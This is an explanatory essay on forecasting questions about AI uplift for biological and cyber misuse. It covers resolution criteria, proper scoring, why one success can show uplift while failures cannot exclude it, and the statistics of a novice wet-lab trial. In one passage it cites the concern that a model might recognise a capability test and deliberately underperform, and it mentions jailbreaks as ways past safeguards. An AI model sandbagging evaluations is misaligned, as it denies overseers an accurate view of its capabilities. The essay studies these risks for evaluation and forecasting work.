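# The asymmetry between demonstrating and excluding AI uplift in forecasting questions

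## What does a forecasting question about AI uplift ask, and how is it settled?

In AI risk research, "uplift" means how much an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The tasks that most worry governments and AI companies are biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In a forecasting question about uplift, people estimate the probability of a statement about it, for instance that a study will find a large effect by a certain date. On that date, or earlier if the evidence is already available, someone uses rules written in advance to decide whether the statement is true, and each forecaster receives a score.

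### Uplift as a comparison

A model that can explain how to grow a virus gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same explanation as easily in a textbook. Measuring uplift therefore means comparing two groups, or the same people in two situations, where the only difference is access to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model has made a new ability possible. The ratio means little without the underlying success rates, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2.

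*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading language models at the time (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the group with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The completion rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

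The results were quite different for tasks done at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Uplift therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The word's meaning also varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting usages: the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI; the UK's AI Safety Institute, for help to bad actors with harmful tasks; and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, for a change in performance from one model version to the next.

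Developers and governments want probabilities because measurements take a long time. The nonprofit Active Site ran Hong and colleagues' trial, which took a team of four more than a year to set up, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that worked on it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Safeguards also take months to develop, so a company that starts building them only after a trial finds danger will be late. Governments have a similar problem with rules. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) write in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that developers and governments both need ways to judge whether a model materially helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse, compared with public tools alone.

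Forecasts of uplift also affect forecasts of harm. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Before the trial's results were out, the respondents' median forecast was a 27% success rate for the group with language models, about five times the true figure. Parry and colleagues later asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

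### The parts of a question

Consider a question modelled on the Active Site trial:

*By 31 December 2027, will a published study show that a language model at least doubles novices' success at a set of harmless laboratory tasks?*

The tasks are harmless in the same sense as Active Site's. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site explains that participants handled low-risk materials and tried to produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own, but the work still required skills that virologists use.

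The claim in italics is too loose to settle by itself because it doesn't specify what counts as showing a doubling. A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for whether it ends as Yes, No or void. Here, they might require that researchers assign novices to the two groups at random, that the success rate with the model be at least twice the rate with the internet alone, and that luck be a statistically unlikely explanation. Neither of the results above would then produce a Yes, because Hong and colleagues used the right kind of task but found no doubling, and Zhang's fourfold gain came from work at a screen. The *FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, since if two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

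A question usually has several dates. On Metaculus, forecasts open on one date and close on another, and the expected resolution date may be later still. The most important detail is which event must happen before the deadline. In the example, that event is publication, so a trial that finishes in October 2027 but is published the following February comes too late.

Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus, though for a few important questions the platform names a person or panel, called a "resolution council", to decide the outcome. Questions often call for a "credible source", which Metaculus takes to include academic and journalistic articles and information from authoritative bodies, provided there is no significant controversy over whether the information is correct. That condition could matter a good deal for questions about uplift, because specialists may well dispute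 the statistics of any study that reports a dramatic effect.

A question's default outcome is the answer it resolves to if nobody has reported anything decisive by the deadline. In the running example the default is No, as it is for most questions of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" This usually causes no trouble because the event, such as a Moon landing, would be hard to miss. Uplift is easier to miss because it can exist without anyone having looked for it.

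Annulment closes a question without scoring anyone when a stated condition is not met. The example question could have included a rule voiding it if no research group publishes a suitable trial. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but a key assumption behind the question has failed, and labels it "Ambiguous" when the facts themselves are too uncertain. Ambiguous questions are not scored either.

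Some researchers who run uplift studies would object to the yes-or-no framing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies and that the aim should be a rich description of how AI changes what people do. A question writer can partly address this objection by asking for a number, such as the ratio the next trial will report, but someone must still run the trial and count the successes.

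### Scoring a forecast

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the recipe: write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. In symbols,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is each forecast and *o* is the matching outcome. Lower is better. Someone who gives the running example a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it resolves Yes and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it resolves No. (A version for questions with several possible answers, which scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* sets out, adds up the squared errors for every answer and so doubles these figures.)

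Suppose that 20% is what this forecaster really believes. The score to expect is then 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 10% in order to look decisive makes it 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17, which is worse, and reporting 50% makes it 0.25, which is much worse. The general rule takes one line of algebra. If the real belief is *p* and the reported number is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

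The forecaster cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the outcome is. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Metaculus uses a different proper score, based on logarithms, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. By the figures in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

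Here *p* is the probability that the question will resolve Yes under its criteria. Whether language models help novices affects the score only by affecting how the question resolves. A forecaster who is sure that they do, but doubts that anyone will publish the right study in time, does best by reporting a low probability.

### Existing, shown and declared uplift

A forecaster who gives 20% on the running example may think there is an even chance that AI doubles what novices can do, though readers can easily take the figure to mean a one-in-five chance of that. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that, by 2027, some model would double novices' success. If there is such a model, the forecaster sees a 50% chance that researchers test it in a suitable trial and publish in time, and an 80% chance that such a trial would detect the effect. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of a Yes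 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Given these beliefs, reporting 50% instead of 20% would raise the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25, and lower scores are better.

It therefore helps to distinguish three claims. Uplift *exists* if people with the model would do better than people without it, whether or not anyone has checked. It is *shown* when a study measures the difference and meets the criteria. It is *declared* when a body with some authority, such as the developer or a government institute, announces it. Any of these can occur without the others. A small trial can find a doubling by luck, and a fact can be probable but impossible to show. Metaculus had the latter problem with a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. Some troops had clearly entered, and probably more than 100, but the administrators found no clear evidence of the number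 and resolved the question as Ambiguous.

Real questions about AI come in all three kinds. *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, on the prediction market Manifold, is about whether a system exists that can meaningfully improve non-experts' ability to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or cause other severe harm. Traders there put the chance of such a system existing by the start of 2030 at 87%. Whoever settles the question will need evidence, though, so in practice it tends to become a question about what someone has shown.

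Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024) depends only on whether the company reports a model as "High" or above on CBRN risk, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. Nine forecasters at one point gave it 40%. *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, on a higher tier of that developer's safety levels, also depends on what the company reports, and a company may raise its level as a precaution without having shown any uplift. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, which stood at 70%, can resolve Yes on either an official statement or a government-backed study. Because the questions have different criteria, the 87%, the 40% and the 70% would not be rival estimates of the same danger even if the deadlines matched.

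Parry and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by asking about a trial that was already under way. For later years, they told forecasters to assume the trial would be repeated, so the forecasts did not have to account for the chance that nobody would run it. The median forecast of the success rate in the group with language models was 7% for a 2026 repeat and 11% for a 2030 repeat. If the internet-only group's rate stayed at 6.6%, the group with language models would need a rate of about 13% to double it.

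A new trial could well find more uplift than those numbers show. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held people back. A forecaster on the running example has to weigh the prospect of a higher result against the chance that no new trial appears before 2028.

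One sound study that finds a doubling can settle the question as Yes at any time before the deadline. Otherwise, the question resolves No only when the deadline passes. Studies that find no doubling can't settle it sooner, however many there are, because a later study may find one using a better method, a new jailbreak (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) or a newer model.

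## Why can one success show uplift when no run of failures can exclude it?

The claim that a model can help attackers is true if the model helps even one attacker with one harmful task, using it in one particular way. The claim that it cannot help attackers covers every attacker, every task and every way of using the model, including ways nobody has invented yet.

### "There is" and "for every"

Logicians write ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every" and ¬ for "not". Let H(*a*, *t*, *m*) mean that attacker *a* has a better chance of completing task *t* by using the model with method *m* than with the tools *a* would otherwise have. The two claims are then

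The model can help: ∃*a* ∃*t* ∃*m* H(*a*, *t*, *m*)

The model cannot help: ∀*a* ∀*t* ∀*m* ¬H(*a*, *t*, *m*)

The claim that H is true for at least one combination of attacker, task and method is the exact denial of the claim that H is true for none. One combination for which H is true therefore proves the first claim and refutes the second. Finding that H is false for one combination proves nothing about any other, so a thousand failures rule out H only for the thousand combinations tested.

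Failures could prove that a model is no use to attackers only if they covered every combination of conditions, such as the user's skill, the time available and the prompting technique, and nobody can list them all. The Active Site trial, for example, leaves open how much AI might help trained biologists, novices with more than eight weeks, or anyone using a prompting technique that the participants never tried.

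Karl Popper makes the general point in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934). He observes that no sighting could contradict the statement "There are white ravens", because nobody can search the whole world, past and future. Laws of nature amount to prohibitions, such as "There is no perpetual motion machine", so one working machine would refute the law, but no number of failed ones can prove it. Popper adds that logic itself favours neither kind of statement. Observation can prove that something exists or refute a law, but not the reverse.

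Popper classed bare existence claims as non-empirical because no observation could count against them. By that standard, "this model cannot help attackers" is more scientific than "some attacker could benefit", because a test could refute only the first. But the second may still be true, so this is no reason to worry less about uplift. Popper also described how an existence claim can become testable. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 (hafnium) until the physicist Niels Bohr derived several of its properties from a theory, so they knew what to look for. Similarly, "some attacker could benefit" becomes testable when someone predicts which people will benefit, at which tasks and by how much.

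### Security that nobody can observe

Computer security has the same asymmetry. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure when an attack succeeds, but can never observe that it is secure. A system can go years without a break-in and still have a flaw that nobody has found.

Suppose an expert says that a long password is necessary for security. To refute this, someone would have to produce a short password that is secure, and no observation can establish that one is. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the expert, since someone could still break in tomorrow. By contrast, one successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is *sufficient*. New information can therefore add to the list of necessary countermeasures but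 can never remove one, which Herley describes as a ratchet. Someone with 100 accounts who followed the standard advice to use a different password for each, and chose random 40-bit passwords, would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

Comparing outcomes doesn't easily show that a security measure can be removed. If people with and without the measure are harmed equally often, its supporters can reply that it matters only when the main defence fails, as lifeboats matter only when the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers currently have an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show up in the data. Because each reply is sometimes correct, it is hard to stop measures from accumulating.

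An AI developer can end up in the same position. If it blocks certain biology questions because it could not exclude uplift, no later observation will show that the block was unnecessary. The developer may still remove the block because it annoys legitimate users, but that would be a judgement about the block's drawbacks. To avoid this problem, Herley proposes stating the conditions and the time period in which the measure should make a visible difference. The conditions must be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever an attack fails, someone can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

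A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, unlike a run of failed attempts, but it applies only to a model of the system. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show that its 8,700 lines of code kept information confidential. Four years later, Spectre appeared, an attack that recovers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program. The proof didn't rule it out because its model of the system omitted those timing differences. A similar proof about a language model would also need a precise definition of "helping an attacker", which is much harder to define than confidentiality.

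### Lower bounds without upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies this reasoning to tests of AI models. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, which gives them a lower bound on its capability. A failure doesn't give them an upper bound, because more training, better tools or different prompting might have produced a success. Nobody has a principled method for telling whether a test has shown the most a model can do. The paper gives the example of a hacking test on which one model's score rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers gave it better tools.

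Two years later, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) described the point as commonplace. It gives the usual explanation, that the claim "this model cannot do X" is only as good as the effort made to get the model to do X. Barnett and Thiergart warn of a further difficulty, that a model with bad aims might recognise a test of its hacking skills and deliberately do poorly.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failure on its own is not even strong evidence, which goes further than the logical point that a failure is never proof. Their claim is about the quality of testing, and it could be right for a hurried test and wrong for a thorough one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses more hopeful wording, describing current tests as "not yet sufficient" to rule out a harmful capability. "Not yet" may be the right description for narrower claims, but no improvement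 in testing will ever be sufficient for the unlimited claim.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that a capability matters for misuse by people, as opposed to harm by a model acting on its own, only if some human can draw it out. Testers who are better at this than every attacker of a certain kind can therefore stand in for all of them. If those testers fail with the model, every attacker of that kind would fail too.

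The argument depends on the testers really being better. They can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task. They lose much of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret. They also think that the tests of 2024 fell short even of the easier standard and would very probably miss important dangers.

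### Does one success really settle it?

A demonstration is decisive only if H is true for the case in question, and H is a comparison between what happened with the model and what would have happened without it. A novice who completes a dangerous task with a model has shown that a person and a model can do it together, but that doesn't show that the model helped. We can't observe both outcomes for the same novice, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice.

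Much published testing leaves this comparison out. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model, and Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises usually stop once the harmful output appears. Reports on them rarely include a group using ordinary tools such as web search. Such a report can show that a model gives out dangerous information, which may be a good reason to fix it, but not that the model provides uplift.

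One success would be enough to show uplift if the person could not possibly have succeeded without a model. But that condition is a claim about every other available method, so it has the same weakness as "this model cannot help attackers". In the Active Site trial, four novices completed the core tasks with language models, and five others did so with only the internet. An observer who assumed that novices could never complete those tasks without a model would have wrongly counted the first four as cases of a new ability.

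A comparison can also mislead by chance. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting uplift if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting it if it doesn't. Someone who gave uplift a 50% chance beforehand should move to 94% after a positive result. Someone who started at 5% should move only to 46%, because from that starting point most positive results would be false alarms. If researchers run twenty independent studies of a model that gives no uplift, the chance that at least one comes out positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A question that resolves Yes on the first positive study could therefore resolve Yes even though the model gives no uplift.

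Vaccaro and colleagues would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real danger, which they argue is the worse error. They therefore advise researchers who test many outcomes not to correct too strictly for the number of tests, and to report both corrected and uncorrected results. This is reasonable advice for a developer choosing safeguards, but it suits a forecasting question less well, because there a false Yes is as much of an error as a false No. A question writer would do well to specify which of the two results counts.

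In Popper's account, a reported black swan refutes "all swans are white" only if people accept the report, and observers make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he recognised researchers can check a suspect observation with further tests, but that those tests can be disputed too. At some point people have to agree to stop testing, and for a forecasting question the resolution criteria set that point.

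A success shows uplift only for the people and tasks in the study, and extending the claim to others takes further evidence. If virologists work faster with a model, the statement "there is some attacker whom the model can help" may well be true, but a government worried about novices has learned little, because experts can spot a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills that no chatbot supplies. The task matters too, as the contrast between Zhang's computer tasks and the Active Site trial showed.

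### A real jump with an unclear gain

These difficulties arise even when the capability is beyond doubt, as with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software, under the name Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later and distinguished the skill of finding a weakness in software from that of writing an exploit, which is code that uses a known weakness to do damage.

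The evidence was clear for exploits. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Anthropic's own tests also showed an advance, as the model often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do.

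Uplift in finding weaknesses was harder to judge. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In a follow-up, Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. But spending on the search had risen too, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding weaknesses was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

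In the missing comparison, similar people would get the same budget, some would use Mythos Preview and the others the best earlier model, and researchers would count what each group finds. An attacker who can hand the whole job to a model gains whatever the model can do, so the attacker's own skill matters less here than in a laboratory. The uplift depends heavily on what the attacker could have used instead, which by 2026 included other strong models.

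Other evidence does not fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an improvement over earlier models, which was significant on simulated attacks with many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In November 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, from the security company VulnCheck, counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers were known to have exploited. Patrick Garrity, who keeps the count for VulnCheck, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The count is weak evidence for that, because it covers flaws that defenders found and reported, and so reveals little about what attackers could do with the same model.

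A forecasting question on whether Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits could fairly resolve Yes. But the same evidence would not settle whether the model makes people of a given skill and budget much more successful at real attacks.

### When failures can exclude uplift

No run of failures can exclude uplift without limits, but failures can exclude a claim that states its limits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing a trial by the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative to the system, which is a good start on a list of limits. A claim about uplift also needs a level of effort, which covers how long people worked, what tools and training they had, and whether the model's safeguards were on. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the related point that a capability claim without these details is only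 a claim about a test set-up. Conversely, if the report of a failed test describes the set-up in full, it supports a modest claim that may well be true.

One such claim, based on the running example, is that eight weeks of access to this version of the model, with its safeguards off, does not double the average success rate of novices at these five tasks, compared with the internet alone. A large enough trial could exclude a doubling with high confidence, or find one. The word "average" matters because a trial compares groups, and an unchanged average can hide a few people who gained a lot. Some uncertainty remains because the participants are only a sample of all novices. But a jailbreak discovered in 2028 would not affect the claim, since the safeguards were already off, and a newer model would not affect it either, since it covers only this version.

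Developers who argue that a model is safe have to define their claims in a similar way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk, breaks the risk down by type of attacker, type of harm and target. In one example, a technical non-expert looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the developer must show that the model does not raise this person to the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer would need a separate argument to exclude help to a skilled criminal group.

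Inferring from failed tests that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires assumptions. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists what a developer must establish to make that inference. The model must fail a set of substitute tasks even after training on them. That training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has, and anyone able to cause the harm must also be able to do the substitute tasks. The testers must be about as good as real users at thinking of harmful strategies, and the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Testing directly shows only that the model fails the substitute tasks. The other conditions need separate support, and critics of a safety claim will usually challenge one of them.

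### Proof and evidence

None of this makes null results worthless. To say that failures cannot prove a model harmless is to say that they cannot bring the probability of uplift to exactly zero. They can still bring it down a long way. Let *U* be the claim that uplift exists, and suppose a planned test will come out either positive (+) or null (−). Then

P(*U*) = P(+) × P(*U* | +) + P(−) × P(*U* | −)

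A forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a positive result would raise the probability, a null result has to lower it. Someone who would treat a positive trial as alarming can't consistently dismiss the same trial when it finds nothing. How far the probability should fall depends mainly on how likely the trial was to detect uplift if it existed.

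Popper denied that evidence can ever make a general theory probable. Forecasters must disagree with him there, because they assign probabilities to uncertain claims, but they can still keep his asymmetry. Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which catch fish even though some slip through. After several careful trials with null results, a forecaster might reasonably go from 20% to 2% on the running example, but the question would still be open until its deadline.

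## How much evidence against uplift does a null result provide?

A null result means a test found no clear effect, which is different from showing that there is none. The Active Site trial is a good case for estimating how much evidence against uplift such a result provides, because it is the largest public trial of its kind and the researchers published enough detail for others to repeat the calculations.

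### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked four hours a day, five days a week. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. Three of the five tasks were core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and multiplying), molecular cloning (assembling two rings of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a task in measuring RNA. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

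Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from all known AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The researchers registered the main outcome, success at all three core tasks, before the work began. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

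The ratio of 0.79 given earlier comes from four completers among 77 people with models and five among 76 without, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the group with models, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

The group with models did better on smaller measures. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was statistically significant, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

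Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence of uplift than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted successive steps and an early lead in a task tends to carry through to its later steps. A statistical model that accounted for the sequence gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

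The main outcome also reflects a small group of unusually able people. If success at each core task had been unrelated to success at the others, about 1% of the internet-only group would have completed all three (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12). The actual figure was 6.6%, partly because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. A model could therefore have helped many ordinary participants without changing the main outcome.

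### Why low success rates weakened the trial

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90%. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, or about 14 and 31 people. Only nine people across both groups completed the tasks.

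| Task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had expected models to help most with cloning. But cloning was far harder than they had thought, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

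With so few successes, the ratio depends heavily on chance. If two more participants in the group with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site acknowledges this and says measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample.

With five completers in the internet-only group, the group with models would have needed at least 13 for a significant result. Ten completers, roughly double the internet-only rate, would still have been a null result. The running example requires both a doubling and a result that is unlikely to be due to luck. In a trial of this size with this many internet-only successes, meeting both conditions requires a completion rate about 2.6 times the internet-only rate.

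Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the observed success rate. They express effects as odds ratios, where the odds are successes divided by failures. The internet-only group had 5 successes and 71 failures, so doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, and tripling them would raise it to 17.4%. The trial had about 36% power to detect the doubling and 73% to detect the tripling. So if models had raised the true success rate to 12.3%, nearly two out of three such trials would have failed to detect it.

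### What the interval excludes

A 95% confidence interval contains, roughly, the effects that are compatible with the data. The trial's interval excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. It is so wide that it also includes models cutting the success rate by three quarters, which few people would believe.

The trial excluded the effect it was designed to find when that effect is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 percentage points, far above the upper limit of 6.9. Their planned rates also imply a ratio of 2.15, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The results differ because doubling a low success rate adds few percentage points.

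Percentage points are often more useful for judging danger because they translate into numbers of people. If 1,000 novices like these made the same attempt, a gain of 6.9 points would mean 69 more successes. METR mentions 15 points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find, and the 2025 data exclude a gain of that size for the models and conditions tested. The same data are much less useful for answering a question about a doubling, like the running example.

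Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The upper limit happens to match the one for the core tasks, but it applies to a single typical task. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate from the same model is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

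These estimates use more of the data than the headline comparison, and they suggest a modest benefit. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the analysis assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. A forecaster can reasonably take 1.4 as a best guess for mid-2025 models, but should not treat it as a finding of uplift.

### How far should a forecaster's probability fall?

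Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that models have an effect of a certain size, and otherwise expects no effect. If the false-positive rate is 5%, a study of a useless model comes out null 95% of the time. If the effect is real, the study still comes out null with probability 1 − power. Bayes' rule then gives

P(effect | null) = 0.3 × (1 − power) / [0.3 × (1 − power) + 0.7 × 0.95]

The trial had 73% power to detect tripled odds, so its null result lowers a 30% probability of that effect to 0.081 / 0.746, or about 11%. It had only 36% power to detect doubled odds, so the same result lowers a 30% probability of that effect to 0.192 / 0.857, or about 22%. At the planned 90% power, a null result would have lowered a 30% probability to about 4%.

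Six independent null results at 36% power would provide about as much evidence against uplift as one at 90% power. If all six trials gave participants the same poor training in using models, they would not be independent. They could all miss the same effect, so the later ones would add little.

How confident someone should be after a null result also depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who was 80% sure of doubled odds should still be 73% sure after a null result from a study with 36% power. People who were already convinced that AI helps novices can therefore reasonably remain convinced, although they should be a little less confident.

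So far the calculation has used only the fact that the result was null, which wastes information. Twelve completers with models would also have been a null result, but would have supported quite a different conclusion from four. A better method is to calculate the probability that exactly four of the nine completers would come from the group with models. That probability is 25% if models made no difference, 10.5% if they doubled the odds of success, and 4.1% if they tripled the odds. Updating on these figures lowers a 30% belief in doubled odds to 15%, and a 30% belief in tripled odds to about 7%.

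The trial is more informative than its power alone suggests, because the result leaned slightly against the models rather than falling just short of significance in their favour. It still provides little evidence about small effects. Someone who assigned a 30% probability to models raising the odds by two fifths would lower it only to 24%.

### When every attempt fails

Many safety tests produce no successes, for instance when testers try 100 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail each time. These results don't provide a success rate to use in a calculation, but they still limit how high the rate could be.

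Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the upper limit is about 3%. The approximation is rougher for small numbers of attempts. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives 30%, but the exact figure is 26%.

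The rule also limits uplift in percentage points, because a model can't add more successes than people achieve with it. If none of 100 novices with a model completes a task, the model's uplift for novices like them is unlikely to exceed three percentage points. The ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it has no such limit, because the rate without it might be close to zero.

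An upper limit of 3% may not be reassuring if attackers can try repeatedly. Someone whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of working has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that every attempt, past or future, has the same chance of success. This is much less reasonable for attacks on a language model than for items coming off a production line, because attackers choose their methods and can learn from what failed. If 100 failed attempts were all variations on five prompts, they may provide little more evidence than five attempts, for which the upper limit is 45%. The rule puts no limit on how often an untested kind of jailbreak will work, because such a jailbreak is not a random draw from the attempts already made.

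The Active Site interval depends on the same assumption, though less visibly, because its upper limit of 2.62 does not account for people who use the models more effectively.

### A null in the laboratory and a large gain at the computer

Zhang's study of computer-based biology tasks appeared in the same month as the trial and used models from the same period. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding tasks, each under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

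The reported gain of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts without models scored 22%. The study had few participants, and all of them knew which condition they were in, but the gains appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

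On the eighth task in Zhang's study, a virology design exercise, the group with models scored 53% and the group without scored 58%. Everyone received the key scientific paper, so the group with models had no advantage in finding it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake. Zhang's overall result is strongly positive, but a question writer who happened to choose this exercise would have had a null result.

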